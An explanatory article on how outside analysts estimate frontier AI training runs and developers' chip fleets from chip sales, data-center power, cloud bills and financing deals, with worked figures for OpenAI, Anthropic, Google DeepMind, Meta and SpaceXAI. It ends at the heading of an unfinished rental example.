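# Estimating frontier AI training runs from chip purchases, data centers and power deals

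## What outsiders estimate, and the units they use

A training run is the process that developers use to produce an AI model. Specialised chips process a large body of data in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a very large cluster of chips and weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of additions and multiplications the chips perform.

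Developers seldom publish that number. When Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiled a list of models above 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), it had to infer the size of some training runs from benchmark scores because several developers had released too little information for a direct estimate. Official paperwork adds little. In the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires, OpenAI ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. That box is the highest on the form and has no upper limit. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers probably withhold the size of a run because rivals could learn much about its cost and method from it.

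Outsiders want to know how large a training run is because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, a regularity that researchers describe with scaling laws. They also want to know early. Training comes before release, often by months, so a new cluster or a large run can point to an unreleased model. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit that the company was training "right now on the first site in Abilene" what he thought would be the best model in the world. The web tracker *GPT 6*, which collects such remarks, includes a guess that he meant GPT-6. But OpenAI has also said that it trained GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at Abilene, the Texas city where it opened the first data center of its Stargate building programme. A listener in March could conclude that an unreleased model was in training but could tell little about which one it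 was.

### Five quantities that people confuse

Press reports and forecasts often conflate the AI chips sold worldwide, one developer's chip fleet, its largest single site, one final training run, and the resulting model's capability. OpenAI's figures show how much these differ.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the amount of hardware that matches the peak speed of one H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation, so the total includes some that were not yet running. The time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center is called the deployment lag. If the lag is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters,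 about 12 million were.

A developer's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given date, whether owned or rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is between a tenth and a seventh of the world's running stock. Ownership is a poor guide to fleet size. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware from cloud companies, so a count by owner would almost miss it. Google owned roughly a quarter of all AI chips, but it rents many of them to customers and runs other products on some of the rest. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly less than half.

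The largest single site, the Abilene data center, had two buildings in operation at the end of 2025 and held 255,000 H100e, about 15% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that it had eight buildings and 1.02 million H100e by November 1, 2026. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one site if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them into one machine.

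A final training run is the run that produces the model, without the experiments that led to it. OpenAI said that it trained Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip) at the Abilene site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If all of them were Nvidia B200s, one of the two chip types that Epoch AI believes the site uses, 100,000 would equal about 253,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks the site had twice that much running when Astra came out, and four times that much two months later.

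A developer uses only some of its chips to train its latest model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute (computing capacity, or the work done with it) about evenly between inference, or running finished models for users, and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anyone who assumes that a developer's whole fleet trained its latest model will therefore greatly overestimate the compute used in that run.

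Capability is how well the finished model performs. Forecasters often express it as a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Capability does not depend only on the size of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was stronger on most tests. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

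Customers install the chips they buy, and a developer gets the use of some share of them. A site holds part of that share, and a training run uses part of the site for a number of days. The run's FLOP depend on the number of chips it uses, their speed and the length of the run. Data and algorithms then determine how much capability the developer gets from those FLOP.

Every link adds error, and the errors multiply. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales reach about 1.5 times above and below the central figure. Its estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers. If each of the four links had a 90% interval of 1.5 times either way, and every error reached the same end of its interval, the final figure would be off by 1.5 to the fourth power, or about five times. Independent errors would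 partly cancel, and the combined interval would be 1.5 to the power of √4, or 2.25 times either way. The error in real estimates probably falls between these two, because the links share evidence. For example, Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from its study of xAI's data centers, so it has to exclude that estimate when it uses ownership figures to infer which chips a building contains.

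This is why estimators rarely go through the whole chain and instead start from the disclosure closest to the quantity they want. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of the data centers it uses, so estimators can work out the size of its fleet without starting from world chip sales. Its remark about 100,000 GPUs gives the scale of the Astra run without an estimate of the whole fleet.

### Units of computing

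FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. Some writers use "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to check which they mean. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's records with an estimated training run above 1e26 FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak speed would need about 1,600 years to do that much computation.

That peak speed is 1.979e15 FLOP/s, or 1,979 trillion operations per second, on numbers that each take up 8 bits of memory. H100e builds on this figure:

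H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979e15

A B200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) and Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66. Headlines that compare companies' raw chip counts can therefore be off by a factor of three or more.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 3.958e15 FLOP/s, which assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves that number because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs do not use the mode. A chip's peak speed usually falls by half when numbers take up 16 bits instead of 8, so an estimate in 16-bit FLOP/s will look half as large as an 8-bit estimate of the same cluster. A real run reaches only part of the peak speed, a share called utilization.

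Hardware names cause larger mistakes than number formats. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 rack contains 72. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* took him to mean server racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e, close to the total chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In the same article, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is plainly the right reading.

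### From megawatts to chips

Buildings and power contracts come in megawatts (MW), so most estimates have to pass through electricity. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment: the chips, the servers around them, and the network and storage that connect the servers. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the two:

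Peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Ordinary PUE is based on average energy use over a period and tends to be slightly lower than peak PUE, because cooling works hardest on hot days.

The table gives figures for one B200 chip at each of these layers. Epoch AI took the multipliers from Nvidia's designs and from industry averages for cooling. The server and IT figures come from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the other two follow by arithmetic.

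| Level | Multiplier on the level before | Watts per B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | – | about 1,200 |
| Server | 1.53 | 1,833 |
| All IT equipment | 1.14 | 2,090 |
| Whole facility | 1.4 | about 2,930 |

We can use these figures to convert Abilene's power into computing speed. The site has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total. At 2,090 watts per chip, that is enough for about 394,000 chips. At 2.53 H100e per chip, those chips equal 997,000 H100e, or 1.97e21 FLOP/s at 1.979e15 FLOP/s per H100e. Epoch AI's own figures for the site are about 2% higher, at 1,019,000 H100e and 2.02e21 FLOP/s.

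The most common mistake in converting power to chip counts is confusing facility power with IT power. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's facility power at 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW in all. Treating that as IT power would give 1.42 million H100e, about 40% too many. Companies do not always specify which kind of power they mean. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this was IT power. If it was facility power, the estimate of OpenAI's fleet would fall from 1.74 million H100e to just over a million.

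Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use on average 60–80% of their power capacity, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. A utility's record of electricity delivered will therefore understate a site's capacity.

### Who makes the estimates

Most of the public numbers come from Epoch AI, an institute founded in 2021 that gives away its data and publishes its formulas. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) introduced a database of data centers with 13 sites in the United States. A year later the database covered 99 sites, which the institute estimated held about 45% of the world's running AI compute, with an interval from 30% to 78%. Any figure from the database needs its date, because the entries change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, second at about 946 MW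 in early November 2026, and by the end of that month the institute ranked it first at 1,246 MW. Many articles and forecasts draw on this one source, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, also uses satellite images, but it sells its data-center model to companies that want forecasts and business intelligence. Outsiders cannot check the model because they see only the firm's public posts. Some of those posts are used in open estimates. For example, Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 is the average of a SemiAnalysis figure and one from the Uptime Institute, a data-center industry body.

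The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise generators, substations and cooling equipment from above, and applies this to sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide is not an independent test of Epoch AI's approach. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they consume. In reply, the Federation concedes that no satellite can see a GPU, but defends the images as a check on construction and a rough measure of capacity. Heim and Pilz have a point about chips, because Epoch AI usually infers the type from sales and ownership records, but they were too pessimistic about power if Epoch AI's error range holds up.

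Individual analysts on forums and personal websites work from the same press releases and trade reports. They often post within days of an announcement and publicly correct themselves when a better source turns up. Many show their arithmetic so that readers can redo it, but nobody reviews it before it is posted. A single entry can also mix quotation and conjecture, as the *GPT 6* tracker does when it adds its own guess to Altman's words.

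## Estimating how many chips a developer has today

Few developers publish how many chips they use, so estimators take a number that a company has disclosed or a reporter has uncovered and divide it by a figure for one chip. They can divide a chipmaker's revenue by the price of a chip, a developer's cloud bill by the hourly rent for a chip, or the power capacity of its data centers by the watts each chip needs. The best method depends mostly on who owns the chips. Google and Meta buy their own, so sales records provide most of the information needed to estimate how many they have. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, so estimators learn more from their rental payments and power use.

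### Chip sales and ownership

Chipmakers report their revenue every quarter. Two formulas lead from that revenue to a lab inside a company that buys chips:

Chips sold = revenue from a chip type ÷ average price

Fleet = H100e the parent company owns × share in operation × lab's share + rented H100e

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval from 676,000 to 930,000. At $25,000 each, the price in Epoch AI's data, they cost $19.8 billion. If the average price was $22,500, the same total would have bought about 879,000 chips. Price is the main source of error in this method. Epoch AI once found that its Nvidia code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than it intended, which lowered the chip counts.

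Google's own chips, the TPUs, are harder to count. Broadcom, which supplies them, reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its third fiscal quarter of 2026, but that sum also covers networking chips (Fierce Network, *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, 2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company was shipping TPUs for Anthropic as well as Google, and increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*). An estimator has to split the revenue among these products, divide the TPU share by a price per chip, and then decide which of the TPUs belong to Google.

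In April 2026, Epoch AI launched a dataset showing who owns the world's AI chips with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. It covers the largest American cloud companies, Chinese customers and only one frontier developer, xAI, and lists a significant minority of the chips under "Other". By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so it doesn't show how many chips OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

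### The deployment lag

Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver, often to a server manufacturer and not to the company that will run the chips. Someone still has to assemble the servers, ship them and install them in a building. Estimators correct for the delay with a ratio:

Share in operation = chips sold up to one lag ago ÷ chips sold up to today

Because sales grow so fast, a short lag means many chips aren't running yet. If the total stock triples every year, 76% of it is running with a lag of one quarter, and 58% with a lag of two. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

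The evidence for that range is thin. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, disclosed in 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. New chip designs can take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after the servers had arrived.

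Applying one typical lag to every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which buyers store two-thirds of their chips for a year and install the rest at once. If the stock triples each year, a uniform one-year lag implies that a third of all chips are running. The true share is 56%, because chips sold in the past year make up two-thirds of the stock and a third of them are already running.

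### Cloud bills

For a developer that rents, the simplest calculation uses what it pays:

H100e = spending rate in dollars per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The spending rate has to be the rate on the date in question, but companies and reporters usually give totals for a whole year. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly between those totals, it would have been about $4 billion a year on the last day of 2024. Epoch AI uses $3.58 billion because it suspects that more of the growth came late in 2025. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e, with an interval from 145,000 to 298,000. Using the 2024 total instead would give only 146,000.

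The price is the least certain input. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis surveyed longer contracts and found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Demand then pushed prices up about 30% in the first months of 2026. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If they are Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, that comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour. The same bill could therefore pay for about three times as many chips under one contract as under another. Some bills also include costs other than chip time, which makes the fleet look larger than it is.

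### OpenAI: power capacity and a cross-check

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts. To convert power into chips, an estimator needs to know which chips the power feeds:

H100e = IT power × H100e per megawatt, added up over the chip types in the fleet

A megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100e of Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, or about 1,210 H100e of Blackwell chips. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales for that year, shifted by the deployment lag. It also assumes that older chips stayed in the fleet, because OpenAI rents on long contracts.

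By the end of 2025, this gives roughly 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell provide 4.01 H100e and draw 4,240 watts, or about 946 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by OpenAI's 1,900 MW gives 1.80 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes the older and less efficient A100 chips, gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

| End of year | Power OpenAI disclosed | Power model, H100e (90% interval) | Spending model, H100e (90% interval) |
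|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The intervals come from Monte Carlo models, which Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the fleet size and repeats this many times. It then reports the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. It says some of the input ranges are guesses.

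The largest uncertainty for OpenAI is still whether the gigawatts are IT power or facility power. The model assumes facility power in one draw in ten, and in those draws it divides the gigawatts by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch AI favours IT power because technology companies usually quote it and because assuming facility power implies a surprisingly small fleet. The spending model independently supports that choice, since even the low end of its interval, 1.14 million H100e, is above the estimate that assumes facility power.

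The deployment lag matters less for OpenAI than for Google or Meta, because OpenAI's gigawatt figures already describe data centers in use. The lag only affects the mix of chips, with a longer lag meaning fewer Blackwells. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, which would have added about 0.9 million H100e if filled entirely with Hopper chips, or about 1.6 million with Blackwell chips. Rounding adds little uncertainty for 2025 but a good deal for 2023, when a figure of 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

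The spending model starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates then imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour. At $1.70, using the 2025 total instead of the year-end rate would give 1.09 million H100e, a third too few.

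The two models nearly agree for 2025, but for 2024 the spending model's estimate is about 30% higher. Part of the gap could be because spending grew mostly towards the end of 2025, in which case OpenAI was paying less than $10.2 billion a year when 2024 closed. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power figures itself, while the spending model needs an assumption about growth within the year. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, put the cost of renting one gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. OpenAI's $24.4 billion for 1.9 GW is $12.8 billion per gigawatt, near the top of his range.

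Nvidia's accounts can be used as another check, though an indirect one, because OpenAI buys almost nothing from Nvidia directly. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI. Companies often name customers that account for more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia did not say whether this one did. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was using at most 13% of the 13 million or more H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The disclosure is consistent with that estimate, but "meaningful" could equally describe 8% or 20%.

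Neither Epoch AI model covers 2026, and cloud spending is the quickest way to update the estimate. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending grows smoothly from the 2025 total, it would reach a rate of about $83 billion a year by the end of December. That would rent 5.6 million H100e at $1.70 per H100e-hour, or 4.3 million if OpenAI's average price has risen 30% with the market. Abilene, with about 1.02 million H100e, would be roughly a fifth of OpenAI's fleet.

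### Anthropic: sources that disagree

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity. The best figure comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widens this to 1.0 to 1.9 GW to allow for error and for the chance that OpenAI meant facility power.

The conversion from power to chips differs from OpenAI's because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI assigns about 52% of Anthropic's power to Trainium2, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimated fleet of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

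Epoch AI based that share on Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centers for Anthropic. Its Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, with more than 600 MW of IT power. An Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, though the evidence is weaker. The two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e in Trainium alone. The upper limit is the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon said it had deployed by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58% of those chips, which is plausible for the chip's largest outside customer.

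Anthropic's spending points to a smaller fleet than its power does. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power was about 74% of OpenAI's, according to the memo. Epoch AI suggests that the two figures may differ because Anthropic's growth came late in the year, its chips were cheaper or less efficient, or the sources used different accounting.

Less efficient chips explain almost nothing, because on Epoch AI's own numbers Anthropic had 865 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI about 890. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, allows a test of late growth. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. It spent $5.6 billion of that last amount in the second quarter, according to UA.News'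 *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

If the reported $6.8 billion for 2025 is right, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half of that year and $3.35 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending rate at the end of December was therefore close to $12 billion a year. That is higher than the $10.7 billion that smooth growth implies, but about half of OpenAI's rate.

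The rest of the gap must come from prices, accounting or a mistake in the memo. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, $12 billion a year rents about 800,000 H100e. That would leave 100,000 to 300,000 for all of Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs, which seems too few because it rented both in large numbers. To afford 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would have to pay about $1.15 per H100e-hour, a third less than OpenAI. That discount is plausible because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Bias in the memo is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had a motive to make its competitor look small to investors, yet the memo's figure is higher than the spending suggests.

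By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending $22.4 billion a year on compute, enough for 1.5 million H100e at $1.70 an hour or 2.2 million at $1.15. The true number is probably nearer the lower end, because in May Anthropic began renting chips from SpaceX at what Epoch AI suspects was a large premium. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that the prospectus contains no gigawatt figures or breakdown by chip type, but calculates from it that at least 66% of the compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

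Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on how chips are counted when cloud companies serve the two developers' models. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models to customers, so Epoch AI includes them, at about 10% of Anthropic's 2025 fleet. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models because Microsoft pays for them. Including them could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

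### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division, share their parents' chips with other businesses. Ownership data gives a fairly good estimate of each parent's total, but the lab's share is much less certain.

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.73 million were TPUs and most of the rest Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running, or 3.42 million. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to customers but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's part of each half:

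DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% of cloud compute + 0.50 × 57% of internal compute = 46%

Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives a fleet of 1.58 million H100e, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million. The 35% is based on a comparison with competitors. Epoch AI thinks Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic does, and Anthropic probably ran its models for all its customers on fewer than 1 million H100e.

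The 57% is closer to a guess, though there is some support for it in Google's accounts. Its parent, Alphabet, reported about $16.8 billion in costs in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mainly of shared AI research. That is not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development spending, but Alphabet's figure also covers staff, data and legal costs. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. That training would fall outside the cloud half, so after adding Gemini for ordinary users, little would remain for advertising, search, maps and translation.

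Meta's AI lab, like DeepMind, shares its parent company's chips with other work, including the recommender systems that choose which posts and ads each user sees. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running chips to the AI lab and adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta rents, for a total of 996,000 and an interval from 606,000 to 1.64 million.

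The evidence that Meta splits its AI chips evenly between recommender systems and generative AI is weak. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI, but that spending also covers things other than AI. If 70% of it went to AI, Meta's statement could be true even if recommender systems took only about 30% of the AI money. Industry commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 put the recommenders' share of Meta's GPUs at 50–60%. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the AI lab.

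A supplier's accounts can help an estimator judge how much of the capacity Meta rents is in use. Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031 and averages about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave reported that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's average rate. Counting the whole contract as running capacity from the day Meta signed it would have included chips that were not yet in use.

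SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest of the five to count, because its parent, SpaceX, owns most of its chips and has published many of the numbers. At the end of 2025, its Colossus 1 site in Memphis held 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the first phase of nearby Colossus 2 held 110,000 Blackwells. Together they equal 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds smaller sites, rented chips and a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase was already running, which gives a median of 635,000 H100e and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Its median was 615,000 when it launched the dataset. Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so those chips now count towards Anthropic's fleet.

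### The frontier developers' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 31% of all AI chips sold by then, or 38% of the running stock if chips took one quarter to deploy and 51% if they took two. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because a longer lag would also shrink the running fleets of Google and Meta. In May 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the five used less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI companies, open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for images, audio and biology.

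Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The slowdown may partly reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Shipments of Google's chips have grown faster. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These equal 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total and more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

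If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry, their share of the world's compute will rise quickly. In May Epoch AI considered a case in which the two had 20% of that compute and quadrupled their fleets each year while the world's stock tripled. Their share would double in about two and a half years. Epoch AI's latest estimate, published in November, is that the stock grew by a factor of only 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the stock kept growing at that rate and the two still quadrupled their fleets each year, their share would double in about 19 months.

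These figures measure peak 8-bit speed, which is a poor guide to how many users a fleet can serve. Epoch AI has a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same year (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of that capacity but only half of the peak speed. The index is a calculated estimate, and when Epoch AI tested it on one model, Kimi K3, a GB300 chip reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI considers conversions to H100e most accurate for training, because training usually depends more on raw speed than on memory.

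## Reading cloud contracts and funding rounds for future capacity

Estimators use sales records, cloud bills and power figures to work out which chips a developer has now. They use contracts, loans and share sales to estimate which chips it will have in a year or two, because developers and their suppliers arrange the money long before the hardware arrives. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Announcements of these deals usually give a sum in dollars, and the estimator has to work out how many gigawatts that sum will buy and when they will be ready.

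### From dollars to gigawatts

The same amount of money implies much less capacity if it pays for building and equipping a data center than if it pays for a year's rent. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per GW of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections. The cost is about $30 billion per GW of facility power. Renting spreads the cost over time, and OpenAI was paying about $12.8 billion a year per GW at the end of 2025.

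Capacity built = capital ÷ capital cost per GW

Capacity rented = contract value ÷ years ÷ yearly rent per GW

An announcement of $50 billion could mean 1.3 GW if the money is spent on building and equipping data centers, or 4.2 GW if it is spent on the buildings alone. If it is spent on rent, it would cover 3.9 GW for one year or 0.8 GW for five years.

Before converting a contract's dollar value into computing capacity, an estimator has to find out whether the buyer can cancel, how many years the payments cover, whether they pay for construction or rental, when the first capacity arrives, and whether another announcement already covers the same hardware.

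Epoch AI applies an average of $38 billion per gigawatt to every site, whatever its chips and opening date, because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Actual costs vary with the hardware, the buyer's negotiated price, and local wages and taxes. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a note for investors, uses a range of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

### A construction example: Anthropic's $50 billion programme

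In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. If that was the full capital cost, it would pay for 1.3 GW of capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans behind the programme, so we can check the estimate against its parts.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose will own the systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1,428 MW of IT power. The owners will lease the data centers to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply Anthropic.

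Epoch AI's rates work well here if each is applied to the right part. Dividing the building loans by $12 billion per gigawatt gives 1.27 GW, 11% below the actual figure. Dividing the TPU loans by $26 billion per gigawatt gives 1.33 GW, which fits "more than 1 GW". Dividing the building loans alone by the full $38 billion would give 0.4 GW, less than a third of the actual capacity. Single sites are harder to estimate, since the loans range from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 billion at River Bend, probably in part because developers put in different amounts of their own money.

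The programme also shows how easily announcements overlap. The original $50 billion, the TPU loans and the building loans add up to almost $100 billion, or 2.6 GW, but they all describe the same project. Customers' and suppliers' figures also overlap. CoreWeave's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, had passed $100 billion by August 2026 (Ruppel 2026, *Digital Power Digest*), and the same dollars are commitments on its customers' books.

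The loan schedule gives rough delivery dates. Lenders release the TPU money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. That is 70% of the total, so about 0.9 GW of equipment should have arrived by then. Some of it will not yet be installed, and construction delays could hold up more.

### A rental example: Colossus 1

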